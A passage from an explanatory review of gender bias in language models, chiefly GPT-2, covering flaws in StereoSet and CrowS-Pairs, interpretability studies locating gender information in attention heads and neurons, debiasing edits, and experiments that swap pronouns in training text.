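Gao and Kreiss got a cleaner result when they repeated an existing test on Flan-T5, Google's family of instruction-following models. Its questions include whether women or men prefer to study a given subject. They added only the words "Gender Bias Test:" at the start. For the largest model, the bias score on one set of questions fell from 0.80 to 0.19. Across four model sizes and two sets of questions, six of the eight scores moved towards zero and two passed it, reversing the direction of the bias.

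The researchers' explanation is that text which discusses gender differs from other text, and that models learned to continue each kind accordingly. This is simpler than supposing that the models know they are being tested, and the researchers don't draw that conclusion. They suspect that post-training strengthens the effect but did not test this.

GPT-2 can't have learned from StereoSet, BOLD or "The woman worked as", because its training text ends in 2017 and all three came out later. Current models were almost certainly trained on papers about them. A good score on a well-known test is therefore weak evidence of how a current assistant will write a story or a reference letter when nobody mentions gender. Gao and Kreiss recommend using varied prompts that don't resemble earlier tests and reporting the range of results. Their six models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the size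 of the effect may be quite different in current assistants.

### Faulty items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Ready-made sets of sentences avoid dependence on a single template, but they are useful only if the sentences are sound. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two tests of how models interpret pronouns. It finds various faults that threaten the tests' validity, including unclear ideas of what a stereotype is and pairs of sentences that differ in more than the group they mention.

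StereoSet's gender section pairs "Her mother was very nurturing" with "Her mother was very masculine". A model may assign the first sentence a higher probability just because "masculine" is an unusual word for a mother. Another item contrasts a young grandfather with an old one, which concerns age rather than gender. One CrowS-Pairs item replaces "women" with "house burglars" in a sentence about murder.

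Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tried to repair both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They checked 462 gender items, removed or rewrote the faulty ones, and made the gender word the only difference within each pair, which left 410 pairs. They then scored 19 versions of three similar models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Other researchers had altered many of these versions to reduce bias. If the two sets measure the same thing, they should rank the versions in a similar order.

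| Version of the two tests | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 |
| Repaired | 0.45 |
| Repaired and rebalanced | 0.67 |

The original correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance. Repairing the items improved agreement somewhat, but large disagreements remained. For example, the standard ALBERT-large scored 50.3 on the repaired CrowS-Pairs, almost exactly the ideal of 50, but 62.2 on the repaired StereoSet.

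The researchers suspected that the tests covered different kinds of stereotype. In CrowS-Pairs, 53.5% of the items concerned roles and behaviour, compared with 22% in StereoSet, which had more about attitudes and beliefs. When the researchers gave each of four kinds of stereotype equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.67. This figure is imprecise because it comes from 19 models, many of them variants of one another. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 0.86.

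StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs agreed most on personality traits, at 0.79. They agreed least on roles and behaviour, at 0.30, which is not statistically significant. That category includes occupations, the subject of the prompt "The woman worked as". Neither this comparison nor the repairs involved GPT-2, but GPT-2's published scores come from the unrepaired items.

Even two tests that agreed might not predict what a model does in use. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reported this problem in their 2021 paper, *Intrinsic bias metrics do not correlate with application bias*. Intrinsic metrics are computed from a model's own probabilities or representations, while application bias appears when a program sorts CVs or works out whom a pronoun refers to. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that mismatched test data may explain part of this lack of correlation too. Counting jobs in GPT-2's continuations is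 less affected by the problem if the model is used to write text, because the test then measures the behaviour itself. It remains a poor guide to how a CV-screening program built on the same model would treat women.

### People who are neither men nor women

Paired prompts about "the man" and "the woman" leave out people who are neither, as does most of the research. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) cites a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, over 93% of which treated gender as having two categories.

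Their own study covered 16 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. They used prompts such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of "a man", "a woman" and five other terms, including "transgender" and "nonbinary". For every model and prompt, either "a man" or "a woman" was the most probable of the seven. In several models, words such as "genderqueer" were less likely than random nouns such as "windscreen", which suggests that these models had barely learned that the words describe people.

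The researchers also compared the probability of 110 illnesses appearing after each term. Relative to "a man", the terms for transgender and gender-diverse people raised the probability of mental illnesses more than that of physical ones. In GPT-2, "a woman" had the same effect. A test that only swaps "man" and "woman" could detect the effect for "a woman" but not the effects for transgender and gender-diverse people.

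Larger models associated "man" and "woman" more strongly with sex characteristics, and the rank correlation between model size and the strength of the association was 0.89. It is debatable how far this counts as bias. Most people with a uterus are women, so a better model of English will make "a woman" more likely in that context. Hafner and colleagues object that linking these words narrowly to sex characteristics excludes transgender people and harms women who can't or don't want to become pregnant.

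Replacing "he" and "she" with "they" does not test how GPT-2 treats nonbinary workers, because "they" often means only that the writer has not specified a gender. The prompt would have to describe the workers with words such as "nonbinary", and the results might then depend mainly on how rare those words were in GPT-2's training text.

### Which findings recur?

The direction of bias for strongly gendered jobs is the most dependable result. In DeepMind's test, the jobs most associated with women included nurse, receptionist and secretary, and those most associated with men included carpenter, sheriff and technician. Kirk and colleagues had earlier used a different model, GPT-2, and a different measure, with prompts that gave the gender and left the model to supply the job. They also found nurse and receptionist among the most common jobs for women.

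Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, reanalysed a 2020 study of BERT and 60 occupations with a stricter statistical method and got much the same results. They treated the templates and job titles as random samples from a larger set and gave less weight to sentences that BERT rated as unlikely. A positive score means BERT associated the jobs more with men.

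| Jobs, by who does them in the United States | Original score | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | −1.18 | −0.83 |
| Evenly split | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Mostly men | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The score for jobs held mostly by women shrank by almost a third, but no score changed direction. Shrestha and colleagues reused the original templates, so their result tests the analysis more than the wording. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024) tested several models with three methods: filling gaps, judging whole sentences and completing unfinished ones. They found that pronoun choices correlated positively with the real gender split in American jobs, and that the method affected the results more than the choice of model did.

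The lean towards men for jobs with no strong gender association also recurs. It appears in BERT's score for evenly split jobs, in GPT-2's pronouns, and in Gopher, which leaned male for about two thirds of the 76 jobs.

Jobs with weaker gender associations are less predictable. "Teacher" was among the five most common jobs for women in GPT-2's continuations, yet it was close to neutral in DeepMind's test. "Hairdresser" was also close to neutral in that test, although most hairdressers are women.

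Claims about which model is more biased are the least reliable. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) reports that bias rose with size in RoBERTa and in T5, a Google model, on the prompt "[he or she] worked as a [job]". StereoSet found a similar trend in GPT-2. But DeepMind found no consistent trend in Gopher, and Alnegheimish and colleagues got different rankings of GPT-2's sizes from their two sets of prompts. Claims that one model is fairer than another therefore need testing with several templates and more than one measure. Claims that a treatment made a model fairer need the same testing, because changing a verb can move the score as much as the treatment does.

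## Where inside GPT-2 does gender information act?

Counting continuations shows that "man" and "woman" lead GPT-2 to write different text, but not how this happens inside the model. To find out, researchers alter numbers inside the model while it processes a prompt and measure how its predictions change. Their results suggest that gender information enters in the earliest layers, at the word that carries it, and that attention heads in later layers move it to the position where GPT-2 predicts the next word. Editing these parts has reduced stereotypes only a little, and the same parts seem to help with ordinary grammar.

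### Attention heads and neurons

GPT-2 represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest version, and every layer updates the lists. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The nurse said that", information about the nurse can reach the list at "that" only through attention heads. Feed-forward blocks then process each token's list separately. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

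A neuron is a single number that GPT-2 computes. Some researchers use the word for a number inside a feed-forward block, but in the best-known study of gender in GPT-2, it means one of the 768 numbers in a token's list.

### Swapping "nurse" for "man"

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies a method from statistics to GPT-2. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The method separates the part of the drug's effect that comes through the aspirin, the mediator, from the rest. In GPT-2, the mediator is an attention head or a neuron.

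For a prompt u such as "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues measure bias as

y(u) = P(anti-stereotypical pronoun | u) / P(stereotypical pronoun | u)

For the nurse, this is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". A value below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype. The researchers then replace the job with a word of the opposite gender, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". The total effect is the proportional change in y:

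total effect = y(after the swap) / y(before the swap) − 1

| Prompt | P(he) | P(she) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

This number would be above zero even in a model without stereotypes. If "he" and "she" were equally likely after "nurse", y would start at 1 and the total effect would still be 12.1, because "he" is the correct pronoun for "man". The measure therefore reflects both the stereotype about nurses and correct pronoun use.

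To find where the effect runs, the researchers record the value of a component z under both prompts and then combine them:

indirect effect = y(nurse in the prompt, z from the "man" prompt) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man in the prompt, z from the "nurse" prompt) / y(nurse) − 1

Both effects are averaged over all the prompts. If copying one component's value from the "man" prompt raised y from 0.14 to 0.21 (invented figures), that component's indirect effect would be 0.5.

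The neuron tests used 17 templates and 169 jobs. To test attention heads, the researchers adapted sentences from WinoBias and Winogender, two datasets about which person a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Continuing with "was caring" makes "she" the nurse, while "was screaming" makes her the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and measured how much the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities changed.

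### Does the effect grow with model size?

| Model | WinoBias, filtered | WinoBias, all | Winogender, filtered | Winogender, all | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled (82 million parameters) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 131 |
| Small | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 112 |
| Medium | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 116 |
| Large | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 97 |
| Extra large | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 225 |

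The distilled model is a smaller, six-layer version of GPT-2. A small GPT-2 with random weights scored only 0.07 on WinoBias (filtered), 0.05 on Winogender (filtered) and 0.12 on the professions prompts, so training produces nearly all of the effect.

Vig and colleagues concluded that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, perhaps because they imitate their training text more accurately. The results on WinoBias and Winogender mostly support this, although the effect on Winogender hardly grows beyond the medium model. The filtered figures exaggerate the effect because the researchers dropped examples with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the positive ones. On the professions prompts, the effect jumps at the largest model but shows no steady trend across model sizes.

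Larger models' better grasp of English could also explain some of the growth. A model can show an effect on WinoBias only if it connects "she" with one of two people earlier in the sentence. A small model that often fails to do this will look unbiased even if it has learned to associate nurses with women. This may be one reason the link between size and bias varies so much between tests, as it did for Gopher.

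The effects also differ by the gender of the job, but the published breakdown appears to have its labels reversed. For the small GPT-2, it lists an effect of 129 for female jobs, 15 for male jobs and 112 for all jobs. An average of 112 would require about 85% of the jobs to be female, but 130 of the 169 jobs on the paper's list are male. The same mismatch appears at every model size. Perhaps "female" refers to the word that replaced the job. The larger effect would then belong to male jobs, which fits GPT-2's general lean towards "he". Vig and colleagues instead explained the difference by suggesting that women's jobs are more strongly stereotyped.

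### A few heads and neurons carry most of it

In the small GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on WinoBias as changing all of them. The first six heads the researchers' search picked were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the model. One head in these layers attends mainly to the person who fits the stereotype, another to the words just after that person, and a third to the other person. Many of the remaining 134 heads reduce the effect, so ten heads can match the total partly because the effects of the others cancel out.

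On the professions prompts, changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that enter the first layer) or the first layer itself. This concentration is less surprising because the researchers changed neurons at the position of the job word, where replacing the whole embedding is the same as replacing the word.

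The neurons also seemed to reinforce one another. In the small GPT-2, their separate effects added up to 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap could come from measuring bias as a ratio. For example, ten parts that each multiplied the ratio by 1.6 would have separate effects adding up to 6 but a joint effect of about 109. Vig and colleagues say their results held under other measures, though.

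Later studies point to other layers. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used three methods and the professions prompts to search the small GPT-2 for these components. Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods, and most of the heads they found were in the last four layers. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) ranked the connections between components, using prompts such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded".

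| Study | What the prompt tests | Parts examined | Main location in small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Whom a pronoun refers to | Attention heads | Layers 4 and 5 |
| Vig and colleagues | Pronoun after a job | Neurons at the job word | Embeddings and first layer |
| Chintam and colleagues | Pronoun after a job | Attention heads at the end of the prompt | Last four layers |
| Chandna and colleagues | Gendered word after a job | Connections | Layers 2 to 6 |

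Most of these findings are compatible. The early layers could add gender information to "nurse", and attention heads in late layers could then move it to the end of the prompt, as Chintam and colleagues suggest. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) traces a similar route in a later model, from neurons in the lower layers through attention to neurons in deeper layers.

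Gender bias can be less localised than that word suggests, though. Chandna and colleagues had to disable about 40% of the connections in the small GPT-2, and 60% in the large one, to cut their bias measure by 90%. Results also depend on the contrasting prompt researchers use, such as "The man said that" to contrast with "The nurse said that". Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid this by looking for what stays constant across paraphrases of the same prompt. In the small GPT-2, they found nine heads in the first three layers that supported all twelve tasks they tested, and these heads helped most on the gender-bias task.

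### From job to gender, and from gender to job

The professions test runs from job to pronoun, the reverse of "The woman worked as". Some of the findings should carry over, because in both cases attention heads have to bring information about an earlier word to the end of the prompt, and "woman" must enter the model through its embedding just as "nurse" does. But the particular heads and the size of the effect may not, because choosing between two pronouns is a different task from choosing among hundreds of jobs.

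There is much less evidence on how gender affects the predicted job. *LM-Debugger* (2022), a tool for inspecting and altering language models, includes a GPT-2 demonstration. After "My wife is working as a", the model's top predictions were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". The researchers searched the feed-forward blocks for parts that promote software-related words and strengthened two of them, 0.002% of the total. The top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". This shows that a tiny change can redirect the choice of job, but not where "wife" had its effect, because the same change might also make the model predict "programmer" after "My husband is working as a".

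In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2023) studied GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model similar in design to GPT-2. They found the direction in the model's internal numbers that shifts its prediction after a name from "he" towards "she", and the direction that shifts its prediction from "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor" towards "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary". Along two matching routes through the model, the pronoun and job directions had cosine similarities of 0.966 and 0.977, where 1 means the same direction. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the words that most strongly shifted predictions towards the stereotypically female jobs were mainly women's names. Words that shifted them the other way included "husband", "brother" and "his".

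GPT-Neo therefore seems to extract a person's gender once and use it to predict both pronouns and jobs. If GPT-2 works the same way, predicting a job after "The woman worked as" would depend on much the same information as predicting "she" after "The woman said that". None of the studies discussed here applies Vig and colleagues' full analysis to GPT-2 with prompts that state a gender and elicit a job.

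### What debiasing changes inside the model

*What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) used the same analysis to test how two debiasing methods change the small GPT-2. Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model on text with the gender words swapped, so that "her study" also appears as "his study". Dropout switches off random parts of the model during training, which can weaken learned associations. The total effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with data augmentation and to 1.86 with dropout. The neurons that changed most were in the embeddings and the first layer, where Vig and colleagues had found the strongest effects. The attention heads also changed how much weight they gave to gendered words.

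The exact reductions are doubtful because Jeoung and Diesner report a total effect in the original model of 3.96 for male jobs and 30.2 for female jobs, but only 2.87 overall, and an average can't be lower than both of its parts. Still, both methods lowered all three figures.

The model did not consistently improve on other measures. On CrowS-Pairs, the share of stereotypical choices fell from 56.9% to 55.0% with data augmentation but rose to 57.6% with dropout, changes of five and two pairs out of 262. On SEAT, both methods produced statistically significant gender associations that the original GPT-2 had not shown.

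A low total effect can even be a bad sign. When Jeoung and Diesner trained GPT-2 to detect toxic comments, without any debiasing, the total effect dropped to 0.12. Replacing a job with "man" or "woman" then barely changed the balance between "he" and "she", most likely because the model had lost much of its ability to match pronouns to people.

### Does editing the located parts work?

Chintam and colleagues tested whether knowing where gender information acts helps reduce stereotyping. They trained only selected parts of the small GPT-2, using about 25,800 sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table's last three columns show how often the model preferred the stereotypical option, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia.

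| Part trained | Perplexity | Grammar test | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 80% | 58% | 63% | 84% |
| Whole model | 34.2 | 77% | 59% | 60% | 82% |
| Last four attention layers | 26.7 | 77% | 58% | 60% | 81% |
| Ten random heads | 27.7 | 77% | 58% | 61% | 83% |
| Ten located heads (best method) | 27.8 | 78% | 55% | 62% | 81% |

Training only the located heads damaged the model far less than training all of it. Training ten random heads also did far less damage, so the damage was smaller because fewer parts changed, regardless of where they were. Training the located heads instead of random ones made a clear difference only on CrowS-Pairs. On WinoBias, the random heads did slightly better, and on the professions prompts the model still chose the stereotype 81% of the time. Training the located heads left the model's accuracy at matching pronouns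 to gender at 95% on a separate grammar test.

While the model processed a prompt about a doctor, Chandna and colleagues replaced the values in its most important connections with those from the same prompt about a broadcaster, a job that the models treated as nearly neutral. This made no lasting change to the model.

| Model and prompt | Change in gender bias | Judging grammar | Recognising names |
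|---|---|---|---|
| Small, "mistake" | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| Small, "miracle" | −19.9% | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| Large, "mistake" | −2.9% | −6.4% | −0.2% |
| Large, "miracle" | −1.2% | −10.0% | −1.2% |

This removed about a fifth of the measured bias in the small GPT-2 with modest harm to grammar, but almost none in the large one, where it harmed grammar more. The reduction in the small model may be smaller than it appears, because the researchers selected the connections with a measure that counts only the probability of male words. That probability can also fall when the model writes fewer gendered words of any kind.

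### Stereotype and grammar share the same parts

The stereotype is hard to remove cleanly, possibly because GPT-2 represents "nurse" as partly female in the same way that it represents "woman" as female. A head that carries gender to the end of the sentence would then do so for both words. Zhang and colleagues found a related overlap in GPT-2 small. Two components that they had classed as specialists in subject-verb agreement, which makes "the dogs" go with "are", also supported the gender-bias and pronoun tasks. Both components raised the model's preference for the expected word more on those tasks than on agreement.

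The clearest test comes from newer models. *GKnow* identified the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed most to stereotypical gender predictions and switched off the top 50.

| Average probability of the expected answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical gender ("nurse" and "female") | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| Factual gender ("sister" and "female") | 91.5% | 79.9% |

The edit weakened the stereotype, but it also made the model less accurate about what ordinary words mean. Testing only on stereotypes would have made the edit look like a success. Stereotypes and word meanings overlap only partly in the model, since stereotypical answers lost almost twice as many percentage points as factual ones. A more selective edit might do better, but it would need testing on both kinds of prompt.

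If changing an attention head changes the pronoun, GPT-2 stores the association between nurses and women and uses it. Comparison with the untrained GPT-2 shows that the association comes from training. But even a perfect map of these parts couldn't explain why the association is as strong as it is, because the head would look the same whether WebText contained the association at that strength or training had made it stronger.

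## How much of the difference comes from the training text?

Experiments on other models suggest that much of the difference comes from the training text. When researchers swap "he" and "she" in a model's training text and retrain the model, its links between jobs and gender weaken, and in one case they reversed. Nobody has published such an experiment on GPT-2. The direct evidence about GPT-2's own training text is a count of pronouns in a small part of WebText.

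### Pronouns and jobs in the released part of WebText

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, counted pronouns in 250,000 documents that OpenAI had released, about 3% of the slightly more than 8 million in WebText. For each sentence with a pronoun, they checked whether it also contained a job from WinoBias, which separates jobs held mostly by men in the United States from those held mostly by women.

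| Pronoun in the sentence | Sentences | With a mostly male job | With a mostly female job |
|---|---|---|---|
| he, him, his | 299,000 | 2.35% | 1.13% |
| she, her, hers | 95,500 | 1.55% | 1.74% |
| they, them, their, theirs | 261,000 | 1.22% | 0.57% |

Sentences with "he" outnumber those with "she" by three to one, so even mostly female jobs appear more often with "he" than with "she", in roughly 3,400 sentences against 1,700. The mix of jobs also differs. Sentences with "he" mention mostly male jobs about twice as often as mostly female ones, while sentences with "she" mention mostly female jobs slightly more often than mostly male ones.

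The same calculation for "they" gives almost the same result as for "he". In this respect, WebText's sentences about men resemble its sentences about people in general, while its sentences about women differ from both. The next table compares WebText with three other corpora that Tan and Celis examined. Its last three columns give the number of mentions of mostly male jobs per mention of a mostly female job.

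| Corpus | "He" sentences per "she" sentence | Job ratio with "he" | Job ratio with "she" | Job ratio with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText (released part) | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| BooksCorpus | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

WebText and the One Billion Word Benchmark are nearly identical on these figures. But Sheng and colleagues found in 2019 that LM_1B, the Google model trained on the Benchmark, was less biased than GPT-2, so these job counts don't explain the difference between the two models. Their study measured regard, though, which is how favorably a text portrays people, and job counts can't show that.

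The counts are also rough. "The nurse told him to wait" counts as a nurse with "he", whatever the nurse's gender, and a sentence with both "he" and "she" counts once for each. Tan and Celis didn't count the nouns "man" and "woman", the words that differ in the paired prompts.

Still, the counts help to check one explanation for why GPT-2 puts so many women into so few jobs. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* cites a finding about OntoNotes, a collection that includes news and web text, where mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to contain a job title. If WebText were similar, GPT-2 would have seen fewer examples of women's jobs. But in the released part of WebText, "he" and "she" sentences contain a job from the list at almost the same rate (3.5% and 3.3%). Women's jobs are still rarer in total, because there are fewer sentences about women. The two measures aren't quite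 the same, since a job mentioned in a "he" or "she" sentence may belong to someone else.

### People don't write down everything they see

Text would differ from the workforce even if no writer were prejudiced. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) describes reporting bias, in which writers rarely state common facts and concentrate on what is unusual. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although the latter may well be more common.

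Colours are a cleaner test, because people largely agree on what colour things are. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that writers mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. People's beliefs can reflect these gaps too. According to research cited in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the incomplete information in what sighted people say.

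Reporting bias could affect mentions of gender in two ways. Writers might mention a worker's gender when it is unusual for the job, as in "male nurse". Or they might treat men as the default and mention gender mainly when the person is a woman. They would then often call a male bus driver "the driver", but a female one "the woman" or "the female driver".

If men are the default, "the woman" would appear disproportionately in passages where her gender matters to the story, such as reports of sexual crimes. GPT-2 would then continue "The woman worked as" in the style of those passages. This would fit Kirk and colleagues' finding that prompts with women's first names produced more ordinary jobs, but it is a guess, because their experiment didn't examine the training text.

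In *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) tested both ideas. They counted how often writers put a word such as "male" or "female" directly before each of 37 job nouns in 119 billion words of Reddit discussions and 3 billion words of Wikipedia.

If writers mainly marked unusual cases, they should mention gender more often for jobs dominated by either men or women than for balanced jobs. The correlation between gender imbalance and mentions of gender was only 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia. On Reddit, the share of women in a job was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.51. Writers added "male" more often to jobs with more women, as they would if they were marking unusual cases, but they also added "female" more often to the same jobs. The researchers take this as a sign that jobs dominated by women make people think about gender in general,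 and connect it with earlier psychological research in which people treated men as more typical of "a person" than women.

With 37 jobs, a correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the marking of unusual cases may still play some part. The pattern for women's jobs was also much weaker on Wikipedia. This matters because WebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, not their comments, and many of those pages came from edited news sites.

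Ju and colleagues noticed that most of the Reddit comments they looked at with phrases such as "female nurse" or "male nurse" were derogatory or sexually explicit. In a sample of 80 threads, the average sentiment score was 0.3 for phrases like "female nurse" and 0.6 for phrases like "male carpenter". If the linked pages showed even a mild version of this pattern, it could help explain why GPT-2 sometimes sexualises women when continuing prompts about work.

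### Does text over-represent exceptional workers?

Kirk and colleagues used reporting bias to explain why GPT-2 split most jobs slightly more evenly between men and women than the real workforce does. They suggested that the training text may contain too many "exceptional cases", such as newspaper articles about male secretaries or female plumbers. If so, the text should overstate women's share of jobs that men dominate and understate their share of jobs that women dominate.

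In an older count of news text, by contrast, the share of women was lower than in labour statistics for most jobs. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) compared American labour statistics for 60 occupations with a 2006 resource that had linked pronouns to nouns in 85 gigabytes of web news. Jobs with a higher share of women in the statistics also tended to have a higher share in the news, with a correlation of 0.67. However, women were 38.5% of real managers and only 5.18% of the managers in the news.

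The suggestion is consistent with the low share for female-dominated jobs but not with the low share for male-dominated jobs. A general shortage of women in the news would explain both.

We need to correct for that shortage before comparing the news with GPT-2, because Kirk and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts about men and women. Suppose the news mentioned men three times as often as women, as WebText does. Tripling the mentions of women would raise their share of managers to about 14%, still far below 38.5%, and their share of doctors from 9.2% to about 23%, also well below the real figure. However, women are a large minority in both jobs, so neither is a good example of an exceptional case. Figures for plumbers or mechanics would be a better test.

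The same correction makes WebText look more favourable to the suggestion. If "he" and "she" sentences were equally common, the split would be fairly even, with "she" accounting for about 40% of the mentions of mostly male jobs and 61% of the mentions of mostly female jobs. But Tan and Celis didn't check whom each pronoun referred to, and pronouns that refer to someone other than the worker push both figures towards 50%. The news count was designed to link each pronoun to the right noun, so it is better evidence, although it covers a different corpus.

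Overall, the evidence is against Kirk and colleagues' suggestion as a general explanation but doesn't rule it out for WebText. An article about a female plumber may use her name throughout and never contain the phrase "female plumber", so Ju and colleagues' method would miss it.

### Swapping pronouns and training again

Counts can't show whether a model's bias comes from the pronouns in its training text or from something else that occurs with them. To find out, researchers have to change the text and repeat the training.

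In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) changed part of the training text for a family of open models that, like GPT-2, predict the next word. Starting from copies saved during training and keeping the text in its original order, they repeated the last 7% of training with every masculine pronoun changed to a feminine one. They did this for models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also tried changing the last 21%.

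On a version of WinoBias in which the model chooses between two pronouns for a worker, every altered model picked the stereotypical pronoun less often than before. The largest model went from favouring the stereotypical pronoun to favouring the other one. Bias scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Accuracy on a test of ordinary language prediction barely changed.

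Since the text and its order were otherwise the same, the new pronouns must have caused the change, apart from random variation between training runs. But a model could get a lower WinoBias score without unlearning a stereotype. If "him" and "her" are the stereotypical answer equally often, a model that always chose "her" would score 50%, the same as an unbiased one. The reversal in the largest model is harder to explain this way. It suggests the model had learned new pairings from the altered text, in which every mechanic who had been "he" was now "she".

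The change was also extreme, because text without any masculine pronouns is very different from text with equal numbers of men and women. The experiment shows that changing the pronouns can alter the bias, but not how much of the original bias came from the imbalance between masculine and feminine pronouns.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more selective change to OLMo 2, a newer family of open models. They found WinoBias sentences in which the model linked a pronoun to the right job only when the pairing was stereotypical. Then, in a short stretch of training text, they found documents that mentioned those jobs and reversed the gender of the stereotypical pronouns, so "he" became "she" for jobs stereotyped as male and "she" became "he" for jobs stereotyped as female.

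| Model and stereotype | Documents changed | Words or word pieces changed | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, male jobs | 12.1% | 0.6% | 82 |
| 1 billion parameters, female jobs | 7.1% | 0.7% | 91 |
| 7 billion parameters, male jobs | 7.7% | 0.4% | 29 |
| 7 billion parameters, female jobs | 4.5% | 0.4% | 18 |

The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in all four cases, and it shrank more in the smaller model. The model had to choose which job a given pronoun referred to, so a general preference for "she" would not improve the score by itself. This makes the result stronger evidence than the WinoBias result for Pythia.

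Nadkarni and colleagues found that even repeating the original training produced slightly different models, probably because of how the work was divided among the processors, so they trained three times on both the original and the altered text. The results for the larger model are still imprecise because each of the 18 pairs accounts for more than five percentage points.

Some bias remained, and the researchers say it had other causes that they did not target. They changed only a short stretch of the training text, and the models had already learned associations from everything before it. The documents may also have contained other clues to gender, such as names, that the pronoun swap did not change.

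### Different corpora, different stereotypes

Another approach is to train the same kind of model on different text. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* describes BERT models of four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters. The researchers trained each size on Wikipedia, on a large web collection called CC-100, or on both in alternation. They then measured how strongly each model favoured "he" or "she" for each of 28 jobs, after correcting for how likely it was to use each pronoun when no job was mentioned.

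The gender gap increased slightly with model size in models trained on Wikipedia and seemed to decrease in those trained on CC-100. Models trained on both showed no consistent trend. The effect of model size on bias therefore depended on the training text, which may partly explain why studies of model size disagree.

To look for the cause, the researchers compared how often pronouns and jobs appeared together in the two corpora. "Professor" and "teacher" appeared with masculine pronouns more often in Wikipedia, and "nurse" and "teacher" appeared with feminine pronouns more often in CC-100. Wikipedia was therefore not more stereotyped for every job, and many of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The corpora also differ in style and subject, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of pronouns the way the Pythia experiment did. "Nurse" and "software engineer" had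 unusually large gender gaps whichever text the models learned from.

### Balancing the text before training

When Jeoung and Diesner tried counterfactual data augmentation, which adds gender-swapped copies of sentences, their GPT-2 had already learned from unbalanced text.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, balanced the text before training. In the original text, male terms made up 2.07% of the words and female terms 1.03%. The team used a small BERT-like model that learns from about 100 million words, so they could repeat the whole training in about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for a standard BERT. The model became biased early in training, while its command of language improved more slowly.

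The researchers compared several changes to the text. Their bias score is an average of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

| Change to the training text | Bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add gender-swapped copies of sentences | Clearly lower | Slower to improve, then close to the original |
| Add copies of random sentences (control) | Slightly lower | Similar loss |
| Delete toxic sentences | Much lower | Slightly worse |
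| Delete as many non-toxic sentences (control) | Smaller reduction | Similar loss |
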